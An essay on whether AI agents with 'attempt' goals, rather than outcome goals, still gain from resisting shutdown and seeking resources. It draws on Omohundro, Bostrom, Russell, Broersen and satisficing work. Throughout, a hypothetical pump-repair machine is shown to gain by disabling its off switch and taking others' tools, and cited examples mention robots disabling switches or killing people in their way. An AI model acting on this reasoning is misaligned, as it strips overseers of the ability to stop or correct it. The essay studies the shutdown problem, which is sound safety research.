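# Do agents that only have to try still gain from seeking power and avoiding shutdown?

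## Two kinds of goal and the usual argument for self-preservation

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI agents with very different aims have the same reasons to stay in operation, gain resources and keep others from interfering with them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form between 2008 and 2012. It worries people who work on AI safety because it predicts trouble from machines whose goals look harmless. A machine for playing chess or mending equipment would have a reason to resist being switched off, even though no engineer had given it one. Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind agents that aim at a result, such as winning games or making paperclips. An agent could instead have the goal of trying for the result, and it is far from obvious that the same argument applies to it.

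### Agents and what they aim at

An agent is anything that chooses its actions to pursue a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His description applied whether engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may face. A utility function gives each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of the utility U over all outcomes o, weighted by each outcome's probability under π.

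E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

The agent in the standard argument picks the policy that maximizes this sum. For a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't, one can set U to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the sum then equals the probability of success.

Omohundro expects capable machines to choose this way because other ways of choosing waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles without ending up better off by his own standards. He thinks a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would fix such faults. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less convinced by a related argument about incoherent probabilities. A clever bookmaker could take money from an agent with incoherent probabilities, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker loses little by leaving them as they are. In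 any case, the argument for self-preservation requires only that an agent prefer a higher chance of meeting its goal to a lower one, which is much less than perfect coherence.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets. A machine could likewise preserve itself because doing so helps it achieve some quite different goal, with no separate urge to survive.

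Final goals can also differ in a way that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom discusses. An agent meets an outcome goal only if a stated result A comes about, but it meets an attempt goal if it tries to bring about A, whether or not A comes about. The two are easy to confuse because an agent with an outcome goal also tries to bring about its result, and Omohundro's own description of an intelligent system includes the word "attempting". They differ in the utility they assign to failed attempts. If a machine works all afternoon on a broken pump and the pump stays broken, that history has no value under the outcome goal of repairing the pump, but it may have as much value as a success under the attempt goal. How much effort counts as trying, and what kind, is a separate and difficult question.

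### The argument of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that systems with harmless-looking goals would need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully. His example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so every future in which someone unplugs it scores very low. Expected utility weights each future's score by its probability, so an action that makes unplugging less likely raises the robot's expected utility, unless the action's other effects lower it by more. Preventing the unplugging therefore becomes an instrumental goal. Because the utility function counts only chess, nothing in it weighs against harsh means. Omohundro concludes that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has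 a reason to stop him permanently.

The argument for acquiring resources is much the same. The robot would win more games with more computing power to run its algorithms or more money for chess books and tutors, and its goal gives it no reason not to steal them. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal, so Omohundro expects very different systems to seek them. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

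An agent can also have a reason to resist changes to its goals. If someone altered the chess robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess. That outcome scores lower under its present utility function, so the robot has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom thinks that for software, the incentive to preserve final goals is more fundamental than the incentive to survive. A program that can copy itself needs no particular body, as long as something continues to pursue the same goals.

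Bostrom turned the example into a general thesis. He wrote that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His argument for self-preservation applies only if the goal extends some way into the future, because otherwise surviving would not help the agent achieve it. He thinks a modest goal offers little protection. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then spend more resources checking that there really are 32. Each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded, and the agent would keep checking as long as it had no better use for the effort. Bostrom also expects such an agent to remove threats to itself where it can, and those threats might include people.

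Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up this argument in a line quoted in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell wrote that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill people who might get in the way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, stresses that the robot needs no survival instinct for this. It may be indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and still avoid death because death would keep it from its objective.

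Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disputed this argument in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell offered a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best strategy includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that the motive disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that nobody sensible would build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, so it is probably not the robot's best plan. Russell is right within the model, but these replies concern how often it fits the world. LeCun's first point does show that the incentive lasts only as long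 as the task, unless the robot keeps checking its work, as Bostrom's paperclip maker would.

Philosophers have since examined the difference between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might serve many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some goals do not favour the usual means at all. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the scholarly version of the paper, Gallow also asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He reports three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that give the agent more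 choices later. He found no such bias towards survival or resources as such.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related complaint. Bostrom moves from "this would help with the goal" to "agents will pursue this". Thorstad thinks the second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his projects, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Predicting catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

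Both critics weaken broad forecasts about what most machines will pursue. They do much less to weaken the argument when it is applied to a single agent whose goal and options we can write down, because we can then calculate which option best serves the goal. The engineering difficulty also remains with a single agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named it the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*. In Thornley's wording, the task is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

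### The pump

In an invented example, a machine has four hours to repair a pump. If nobody interrupts it, it succeeds with probability 0.8. Interruption here means any outside act, including shutdown, that stops the agent before it has finished. The operators interrupt the machine halfway through with probability 0.25, and the repair then fails.

The machine can also disable its off switch before it starts. That takes 15 minutes and rules out interruption, but it leaves less time for the work and lowers the chance of success to 0.75. (The loss is proportional: 15 minutes is a sixteenth of four hours, and 0.05 is a sixteenth of 0.8.)

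Suppose the machine has the outcome goal. Its utility is 1 if the pump works at the end and 0 if it does not, so the expected utility of each policy is the chance that the pump works at the end under that policy.

| Policy | Chance of no interruption | Chance of success if uninterrupted | Chance of a working pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Disable the switch first | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

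The agent compares 0.60 with 0.75 and disables the switch. It accepts doing the job slightly less well to be sure that nobody will stop it. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent places too low a value on the case where the button is pressed, it will accept some loss to make a press less likely.

Whether a machine gains by disabling its switch depends on how likely it is to be interrupted. Let q be the chance of interruption, s the chance of success without interference, and s′ the chance of success after spending time on the switch. Disabling the switch improves the machine's chance of success whenever s′ is greater than (1 − q) × s. With the pump's figures, this holds when q is above 0.0625. A machine that expected the operators to interrupt one repair in twenty would leave the switch alone, but one that expected them to interrupt one in ten would disable it.

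The machine's reason to interfere with the switch depends largely on two features of the set-up. First, the repair is its only goal, which Thorstad warns against assuming. If the machine also valued leaving the switch alone at more than 0.15 on the same scale, it would leave it alone. Second, the operators' decision is simply bad luck for the machine, because it carries no information about whether the pump is worth repairing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a human presses the switch at random, a robot never does better by waiting for permission than by choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. Their robot gains from a working switch only when it is unsure what the human wants and the human's choice is reasonably good evidence about it, whereas the pump machine is certain of its goal.

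If the same machine has the attempt goal, it only has to try to repair the pump. Failing after four hours of real effort doesn't count against it. The gap between a 0.60 and a 0.75 chance of a working pump is therefore irrelevant to its goal, and no longer seems to be a reason to spend 15 minutes on the switch. But when the operators stop the machine at the two-hour mark, they also end its attempt to repair the pump.

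## What counts as trying

If the operators stop the pump machine after two hours, they may or may not keep it from meeting its attempt goal, depending on what counts as trying to repair a pump. If two hours of work are enough, the machine has met the goal before they arrive. If trying means using the whole afternoon as well as possible, it may not have. Philosophers and logicians have proposed several accounts of trying, which give different answers. Most of them had people in mind, and none considers a machine whose final goal is to try, so each conclusion about the pump machine extends their views.

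### Trying that cannot fail

People use "try" both loosely and strictly. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) imagine someone who promises a friend to try to climb Mount Everest. She trains hard and buys plane tickets to Nepal, but a pandemic forces her to cancel. She would mislead a stranger by saying she had tried to climb Everest, but if her friend asks whether she even tried, she can truthfully say yes, because she bought the tickets. The loose and strict uses also differ in how much effort they require. A tennis player who says she can beat someone "without even trying" means without trying hard, but in a weaker sense even a person who raises an arm with no effort has tried to raise it.

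Holguín and Lederman study the most permissive sense of trying, which they call pure trying. In this sense, buying the tickets counts, and any amount of effort can be enough. They suspect that everyone who tries in some stricter sense also tries in this one. They set aside the criminal law's notion of an attempt, which requires certain standard steps beyond mental preparation.

Holguín and Lederman's main claim is that trying is "agentially perfect", meaning that, necessarily, everyone who tries to do it does it and everyone who does it tries to do it. Very little of what people do qualifies. A tired parent can try to stay calm and still fly into a rage. Perhaps nobody can try to think about Confucius without thinking about him, but people also think about him without trying, for instance when someone mentions his name. Holguín and Lederman think trying does qualify. Whoever tries to try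 to lift a rock thereby tries to lift it, and whoever tries to lift it also tries to try to lift it. They think "trying" and "trying to try" are two descriptions of the same thing.

They argue for this partly by analogy. Someone who has begun to quit drinking has also begun to begin to quit, and it would be bizarre to give different dates for the two. Trying isn't simply beginning, because a person can begin to fall by accident, but they think the two are similar enough for the same pattern to hold. They also ask what a counterexample would look like. Suppose a man reports that he didn't try to lift a rock with his mind, but he did try to try. It is hard to say what went wrong, or whether he would have managed to try if he had scrunched up his face differently. In the other direction, if a friend advises you to try to try something impossible, you can follow the advice by pushing at a wall.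 That makes sense only if trying to push the wall over is already a case of trying to try.

Holguín and Lederman admit that these arguments would not be enough on their own, and much of their case is that the objections fail. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that talk of trying to try was unintelligible, but people can understand the friend's advice and act on it. Another objection is that animals cannot try to try because they have no concept of trying. Holguín and Lederman reply that a bear can try to eat a smartphone without having any concept of a smartphone.

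In a harder case, a yoga teacher tells a class not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. One student breathes from the diaphragm in a deliberate, unnatural way. He seems to have tried to do it without trying to try, since he was trying *not* to try. Holguín and Lederman answer that a person can try to do something and try not to do it at the same time. For example, a darts player who has learned that she hits the bullseye most often by aiming a foot above it may try to hit it by trying not to. They also suspect that the objection confuses trying with conscious trying. The student didn't consciously try to try, but he may still have tried to, just as tennis players try to put spin on a ball without thinking about it.

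The remaining objection is that people may be able to try to do only what they believe possible. If so, someone certain that nobody can square the circle could not try to square it. She might still believe, mistakenly, that people can try to do the impossible, and so she might try to try to square it. She would fail to try, so trying would not be agentially perfect. Holguín and Lederman therefore need to show that people can try to do what they believe they cannot do.

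### Trying without belief, desire or intention

Their main example is a brick wall that someone is certain she cannot push over. She might try anyway, for exercise or to prove that she isn't strong enough. The philosopher Colin McGinn would disagree, because he holds in *Trying* that a person who believes it impossible to jump to the moon cannot try to do it. She can only try to jump part of the way, or act as if she were trying. McGinn thinks that people also cannot try to do what they believe is unavoidable, such as closing an eyelid that they feel closing by reflex. He also denies that anyone can try to try to open a letter, because trying is not an action that one could attempt.

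Holguín and Lederman point out that if the wall fell over, it would be strange for the woman to say "I was only pretending to try." If she worked for a company that makes walls, and was showing its shareholders that nobody could topple this one, pretending would make the demonstration a fraud. In their view, some things seem impossible even to try only because people have no idea how to try them. Most people who are asked to lift a rock while standing still don't know where to start, but if they are asked to lift it with their minds, they stare at it, screw up their faces and imagine it rising. A teacher who knows that nobody can trisect a 60° angle with straightedge and compass can also try it in front of a class, to show that it doesn't work.

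The shareholders are good evidence about how people use the word, although McGinn could reply that the woman is really trying to push as hard as she can. The disagreement has practical effects for a machine. Suppose the pump machine comes to believe that the pump is beyond repair. It can keep trying on Holguín and Lederman's account but not on McGinn's, so if McGinn is right, it can no longer achieve its attempt goal. It would then have had a reason, before forming that belief, to avoid the evidence or to hoard spare parts so that repair always seemed possible.

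Holguín and Lederman argue that trying doesn't require wanting to succeed either. In their example, you are playing chess against a friend who has a 99% chance of winning. Losing would devastate her, and so would noticing that you weren't trying your hardest. You don't care who wins. Your best option is to try your hardest to win, even though you don't want to win and, they add, don't intend to. An agent with an attempt goal would be in a similar position, because it has a reason to try that is not a reason to succeed.

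In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig (2021) thinks that trying does involve an intention to succeed. On his account, "she tried to open the door" is shorthand for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", such as turning the knob or pushing with her shoulder. Philosophers call such an account deflationary because it treats trying as nothing more than other things that people do. The "something" can even be less than an action. A man who doesn't know that a drug has paralysed him can try to raise his arm without moving a muscle, because he has started to carry out an intention to raise it.

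On both Ludwig's account and Holguín and Lederman's, anyone who sets out to try is already trying. The accounts seem to contradict each other flatly, because Ludwig denies that anyone can try to try. But his reason is that the first steps towards doing something with the intention of opening a door are just the first steps towards opening the door. "Trying to try" sounds odd because it describes nothing separate from trying that could fall short of it.

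They disagree about preparation. Ludwig counts flying to Kathmandu as preparing to attempt Everest, and buying paint as preparing to paint the house. For him, a step is part of the attempt only if it is part of the activity the person intends. Carrying paint from the can to the wall is part of painting, but carrying the can to the house is not. If the operators stopped the pump machine while it was fetching a spanner, it would have tried to repair the pump in the permissive sense but not in Ludwig's. Disabling the off switch would also be preparation on his account, because it makes the repair more likely to be finished but isn't part of repairing a pump.

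The dispute about whether trying requires intending to succeed matters more. Suppose someone offers you a million euros to try to run a mile in under five minutes, and will pay whether or not you succeed. You have a reason to try, but apparently no reason to run that fast. Some philosophers conclude that you can try without intending to succeed. Ludwig holds that trying requires this intention, so the offer gives you a reason to intend to run that fast, even if you believe you can't.

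Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006) take the other side in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*. They use a similar story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for attempting a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he solves it. Belton can attempt the problem without intending to solve it, because in their logic an agent attempts an action exactly when it has the goal of attempting it, and having that goal does not entail having the goal of performing the action. The attempt amounts to performing the action if the right conditions hold. Someone whose tied arm moves only a few centimetres still attempts to raise it, as does someone whose paralysed arm doesn't move at all.

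The pump machine with the attempt goal is in Belton's position. If Lorini and colleagues are right, it can work on the pump with no aim beyond the work. If Ludwig is right, it has to intend to repair the pump to try at all. It would adopt that intention as a means, as the runner does for the money, and not as a final goal, so it would have no reason to protect the intention once it had tried. While the intention lasted, though, the machine would be aiming at a working pump, and an observer might not be able to tell whether it had the attempt goal or the outcome goal.

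### The best choice available

Neither permissive trying nor Ludwig's account requires anyone to try *well*. Holguín and Lederman say that an excellent tennis player can try to beat a weak one with her non-dominant hand. The computer scientist Jan Broersen starts from the opposite idea, that an agent attempts something only if it takes the best choice it has. Broersen (2011), *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, uses a formal theory of agency called stit, short for "seeing to it that". Agents in this theory choose at the same moment, and their choices together determine the next state of the world. An agent knows what it is choosing but has only beliefs about what the others, which can include nature, are choosing. For example, someone might try to open a door, thinking it unlikely that anybody is holding it shut from the other side, and fail because somebody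 is.

Broersen measures an agent's prospects with a chance-of-success function. In simplified notation, the believed chance of success for a choice c and a result A is the total probability that the agent gives to the next states in which A holds, given that it chooses c.

CoS(c, A) = Σ P(s | c), summed over the next states s in which A holds

Choosing c is an attempt at A if it meets two conditions:

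- CoS(c, A) ≥ CoS(c′, A) for every available choice c′
- CoS(c, A) > CoS(c″, A) for at least one available choice c″

The definition sets no minimum chance of success, which Broersen explains with the example of a lottery ticket. Buying one can be an attempt to win the jackpot even though the chance is tiny, so it would be wrong to require a chance of, for example, at least one half. It would also be wrong to count every choice with some chance of success. A choice that brings about A with probability p brings about not-A with probability 1 − p, so buying the ticket would be both an attempt to win and an attempt not to win. Broersen concludes that attempting is comparative. Buying the ticket is an attempt to win because the alternatives offer a lower chance of winning.

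Requiring a strictly worse alternative removes the contradiction. Suppose c is an attempt at A, and c″ is a choice with a lower chance of A. Then c″ has a higher chance of not-A than c does, so c isn't the best choice for not-A and can't be an attempt at it. The requirement also rules out attempts at the impossible, because if the agent gives A a chance of 0 whatever it does, no choice is worse than any other. Pushing the brick wall for exercise is therefore not an attempt to push it over. For the same reason, nothing counts as an attempt at A when A is certain under every choice. Broersen thus uses probabilities to reach roughly the limits that McGinn set on trying.

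Suppose the machine's task is to repair a pump with a worn seal, and the repair takes a single step. The machine assigns a 0.8 chance of success to replacing the seal, 0.3 to tightening the bolts and 0 to doing nothing. Only replacing the seal is an attempt to repair the pump. On a more badly damaged pump, the chances might be 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Replacing the seal would still be the only attempt, and just as good an attempt as before.

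The definition is too strict as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "trying". Suppose Broersen's lottery player can afford two different tickets. Buying both gives her a better chance of the jackpot than buying one, so by the definition she hasn't tried to win if she buys only one. The definition is also too generous, because it ignores what the agent is aiming at. Holguín and Lederman retell Michael Bratman's case of someone who runs a marathon in heirloom shoes, knowing that the race will almost surely destroy them. Plausibly, the runner isn't trying to destroy the shoes. But if the only choices are running and staying at home, running is more likely to destroy them, so the definition counts it as trying to destroy them.

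These faults matter less to a designer than they would to a philosopher of language. Someone who gives a machine an attempt goal needs a condition that a utility function can express, even if it doesn't capture what English speakers mean by "try". Holguín and Lederman offer no such condition, since they suspect that nobody can define trying in simpler terms. Ludwig's condition requires a way to tell what a machine intends, while Broersen's requires only a list of choices and the machine's own probabilities.

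The time limit is a bigger obstacle, because his definition covers only the next step. If the repair takes four hours and each step takes a minute, nothing the machine does in the first three hours can produce a working pump in the next state. Each of those choices has a 0 chance of success, so none counts as an attempt to repair the pump. Applying the definition to long tasks requires judging each choice by its chance of success at some later time, or comparing whole policies instead of single choices.

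### Which attempt goals can fail

Suppose the pump machine has an attempt goal in the permissive sense, with utility 1 if it tries to repair the pump and 0 if it does not. Once it first turns the spanner, it has tried, and nothing that happens later can change that. The operators interrupt only halfway through, so the machine is certain to meet this goal whether or not it disables its off switch. Better tools, more money and more computing power would make the repair more likely to succeed, but they would not increase the machine's utility, because it is already certain to try.

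The argument applies only once the machine is in a position to act. Holguín and Lederman point out that agential perfection doesn't guarantee that anyone is able to try. They imagine a neuroscientist who implants a chip that kills a person just before he would try something. The person never tries, though he hasn't failed at trying either. A machine is in the same position if someone switches it off before it starts to turn the spanner. Ludwig also considers, without settling the question, whether an attempt needs some real connection with its object. It sounds wrong to say that Jack tried to start a car when there was no car to start. If an attempt does need that connection, taking the pump away would also take away the machine's chance to try.

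Goals about later attempts are even more exposed to failure. A machine with the goal of trying to repair the pump tomorrow can set an alarm tonight, and the alarm can fail. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’*, Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin let agents attempt to change what they or other agents attempt, and an agent succeeds only if it controls those attempts. In their version of the Odyssey, the sirens can make Ulysses attempt to reach their island, but he stays on his ship because he has already given up control over whether he gets there. Holguín and Lederman could accept all this, because getting oneself to try later is different from trying to try now. A goal of trying tomorrow is an outcome goal whose outcome is the agent's own future conduct, which other people can prevent.

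An attempt goal that is nearly impossible to fail also gives the operators very little. The machine could turn the spanner once and stop, or it might even stare at the pump and imagine it working, as people do when they try to lift rocks with their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky complains in *Trying to Try* that people also settle for too little, because almost any effort convinces them that they tried their hardest. Operators who want pumps repaired have to set a more demanding attempt goal, which the machine can fail to meet.

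How much more is a matter of degree, but three readings cover the main possibilities. The weakest is minimal trying, where the agent meets its goal if it does anything at all with the aim of bringing about A. This is close to pure trying, except that mere preparation, such as buying tickets, doesn't count. The pump machine meets this goal with one turn of the spanner.

On a more demanding reading, each time the agent chooses, it must take an option that it believes has the highest chance of A among those available at the time. This follows Broersen's definition but allows A to come about later. The machine fails if it tightens the bolts when it believes that replacing the seal is more likely to work, even if the bolts turn out to be the problem. It doesn't fail just because its best option is a poor one, so a machine with a single spanner can meet the goal as fully as a machine with a whole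 workshop. What the goal requires depends heavily on which options the agent has, and in particular on whether they include fetching better tools or disabling the switch.

The most demanding reading is trying as hard as possible over time. The agent has to follow a policy that gives A the best chance over the whole period, much as agents in the logic of Herzig and colleagues keep trying until the change comes about or someone ends the attempt. A machine that works well for an hour and then idles for three has not met this goal. *You're Not Trying* (Sher, 2021) concludes that, among people, whether someone tried as hard as one could reasonably expect matters more than whether she tried her hardest. A designer could write a similar allowance into the goal, but would have to say what is reasonable. Without this allowance, the machine falls short whenever it could have done more for the repair.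 It may also fall short when the operators stop it halfway, depending on how the goal counts an interrupted attempt.

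## When trying hard becomes the same as achieving

Operators who want working pumps would naturally choose an attempt goal that makes the machine try as hard as it can. But the best attempt at a repair is the plan most likely to produce a working pump, so a machine with this goal would choose the same plan as one with the outcome goal.

### The equivalence

Suppose two agents have the same options and beliefs. One has the outcome goal, with utility 1 if A comes about and 0 if it doesn't. The other has an attempt goal that requires it to follow whichever plan gives A the highest chance. The first agent's expected utility equals the chance of A, because outcomes without A add nothing to it and each outcome with A adds its own probability.

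E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o) = P(A | π)

A plan therefore has the highest expected utility exactly when it gives A the highest chance. Both agents choose the same plan, or choose from the same set if several plans tie for best. This follows from the definitions alone. Broersen says something close to it when he describes an attempt in his logic as a kind of maximal expected utility.

In the pump example, the best plan begins with disabling the switch and gives a 0.75 chance of a working pump. A machine that left the switch alone would have only a 0.60 chance, so it would not be trying as hard as possible.

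The attempt goal can even make the machine harder to deter. Under the outcome goal, a competing value of more than 0.15 would be enough to make the machine leave the switch alone. If the attempt goal instead gives utility 1 for following the best plan and 0 for following any other, the machine loses the full 1 by leaving the switch alone, however small the difference between the plans. A designer could make each plan's utility equal to its chance of success, but this gives the same figures as the outcome goal.

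The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. Suppose the machine could spend its first hour fetching better tools from another workshop, which would raise its chance of success without interruption from 0.80 to 0.90. If it leaves the switch alone, fetching the tools raises its overall chance of success from 0.60 to 0.675. Fetching them is then part of trying hard, and neither goal gives the machine any reason not to take tools that belong to someone else.

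The equivalence shows that the two goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, but not how far the agent would act on them. Thorstad found the same gap in Bostrom's argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A machine that can reach only two workshops has no such chance under either goal.

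Goals about one's own choices can also lead to contradictions. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz imagines someone choosing between an apple and a banana who likes apples but has a stronger desire not to maximize expected utility. If the apple were the better choice, taking it would frustrate her stronger desire, so the banana would be better. If the banana were the better choice, taking the apple would satisfy both desires, so the apple would be better. If they were equally good, either choice would frustrate the stronger desire, and the apple would be better because she likes apples. Schwarz concludes that at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. The pump machine avoids this problem as long as its goal refers to the chance of a working pump, which doesn't depend on what the machine values.

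### Settling for little effort

Everyday experience seems to contradict the equivalence, because people who aim only to try often do less than people who aim to succeed. In his 2008 essay *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky writes that someone who sets out to flip a switch normally looks for the plan most likely to get it flipped, while someone who sets out to "try to flip" it wants only a plan that might work. Similarly, someone who wants only to try to make a million dollars can buy a one-dollar lottery ticket and tell themselves they did their best.

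Yudkowsky describes two ways people lower the standard. They treat whatever they feel like contributing as all that was available, and they call their first plan the best after thinking of a worse one to compare it with. Broersen's definition blocks the second because it requires a comparison with every available choice. It blocks the first only if someone other than the agent decides what is available.

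The essay does not measure how much less people do when they aim only to try, though the pattern is easy to recognize. Aiming only to try is not always a fault. In the discussion under *Trying to Try*, one reader replied that he had tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He thought it would have been foolish to put every possible effort into history, because it was hard and not that important. Operators might likewise think it foolish to put every possible effort into repairing a pump that costs less to replace.

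Yudkowsky expects a self-modifying AI to behave differently. If such an AI replaced the goal of flipping the switch with the goal of trying to flip it, he thinks it should end up in a "reflective equilibrium", a stable state in which it plans its own planning. He gives this only a sentence, but an argument for it can be reconstructed. Suppose a plan counts as trying only if it has the highest chance of success that the AI can manage. The AI would then choose the method of planning that leads to the plan most likely to get the switch flipped, and it would use the same test to choose a way of choosing methods. Extra levels of planning leave the target unchanged, so the AI acts as if it wanted the switch flipped. Holguín and Lederman similarly argued that, for people, trying to try is just trying.

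The argument depends on the demanding definition. If any plan that *might* work is enough, an AI could adopt a low-effort planning method, find a plan with a slight chance of success, and have no reason to improve the method or the plan. That state could also be stable. Yudkowsky is therefore right about an AI whose goal requires the best plan, but self-modification alone would not turn a loose standard into a demanding one.

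### Fixing the resources at the start

A designer could try to require a good attempt without making trying the same as achieving. One way is to let the machine use only what it has when the task begins, such as its tools, its four hours and its computing power, and require it to follow the best plan that needs nothing else. Fetching tools from the other workshop no longer counts as part of the attempt, so the machine has no reason to do it.

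This rule also removes a reason to stock up in advance. A machine with the outcome goal that expects to repair a pump tomorrow gains from collecting tools tonight. A machine with the attempt goal can fully meet it with one spanner or fifty, because the goal requires only the best use of whatever the machine has. If the machine also prefers less effort, it may even gain from having fewer tools, since the best plan with poor tools may involve less work.

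Disabling the off switch, however, uses no new resources. The machine needs only its own arm and 15 minutes of its time, so the best plan within the fixed resources still starts with disabling the switch. Talking the operators out of an interruption uses no new resources either. To remove these incentives, the designer has to exclude particular actions as well as particular resources, and has to think of them all beforehand.

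The rule also makes the machine less useful. If the pump needs a seal that isn't in the toolbox, the machine will do the best repair it can with the old one. *Trying to Try* warns people against making do in this way, suggesting that a task may need three times your life savings. The operators could let the machine request parts, but it would then have a reason to request every part that might help and to argue for getting them.

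### Judging only the next step

Another possible restriction, taken from Broersen's logic, is to judge a choice only by the chance of A in the next state. Suppose again that the machine can replace a worn seal in one step. Disabling the switch has no chance of producing a working pump in that step, so it isn't an attempt to repair the pump.

The logic also removes the incentive even within the step, because no agent's choice can limit what the others can choose at the same moment. If the operators press the switch while the machine replaces the seal, the machine's choice at that moment cannot stop them. It could block only later presses, which have no effect on the next state.

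Since no single minute of a four-hour repair can produce a working pump, the designer would have to give each step its own target, such as removing a bolt within the next minute. The machine would still have a reason to do whatever raises the chance of removing the bolt in that minute, but no reason to protect its later work on the pump. The drawback is that the designer has to do the planning. The machine could not decide to drain the pump first unless draining were one of its targets. It also could not run a test that it expects to fail in order to learn from the failure. Another reader of *Trying to Try* says he uses trying in this way.

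Judging each step by the chance that the pump will work *at the end*, assuming that the machine continues as well as it can, would avoid this drawback but bring back the whole problem. At the start of the afternoon, beginning work leads to a 0.60 chance of a working pump and disabling the switch leads to 0.75, so the machine must disable the switch. If it chooses each later step in the same way, it follows the plan with the highest chance overall. Once A can come about later, then, taking the best option at every moment requires the same conduct as trying as hard as possible all afternoon.

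### Accepting a good enough plan

The designer could instead tell the machine how much is enough. Most work on this idea concerns agents with outcome goals, so applying it to attempts extends that work. Even if one working pump is worth 1 and nothing is worth more, a maximizer would still go to great lengths for a slightly better chance of success, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI that has to paint one car pink.

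A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The pump machine has a 0.60 chance of success if it leaves the switch alone and a 0.75 chance if it disables the switch. If the operators ask for 0.70, only disabling the switch is good enough, so a satisficer must do it, just as a maximizer would. If they ask for only 0.55, the machine can leave the switch alone, but it can still choose to disable it. The lower threshold also lets the machine do a worse repair than it could.

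The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* develops this weakness into a general objection. A maximizer never expects less utility than a satisficer in the same position, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. One reader gave the example of Sally, a game-show contestant who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and her expected total would rise to 9.

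½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, which makes the expected total 9. Sally can therefore reach her target by turning herself into a maximizer.

Other readers replied that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the 9, without rewriting herself. She could, but she would then be acting as a maximizer in this game. Their better reply was that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to change. This applies to the pump machine when the threshold is 0.55. Such a machine has no reason to become a maximizer and no reason not to, so the outcome depends on whatever rule breaks ties between acceptable plans. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer.

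Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a statistical result that covers satisficers. Suppose one set of options contains n copies of a smaller set, as may happen when an agent that stays in operation can reach many more outcomes than one that shuts down. If we reassign any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way, the versions that make a satisficer favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller one by at least n to one. The same result holds for an agent that always picks the worst option, so it depends on the number of outcomes in each set, not on how hard the agent tries. It therefore can't predict what a satisficer will do with one particular goal, such as repairing a pump.

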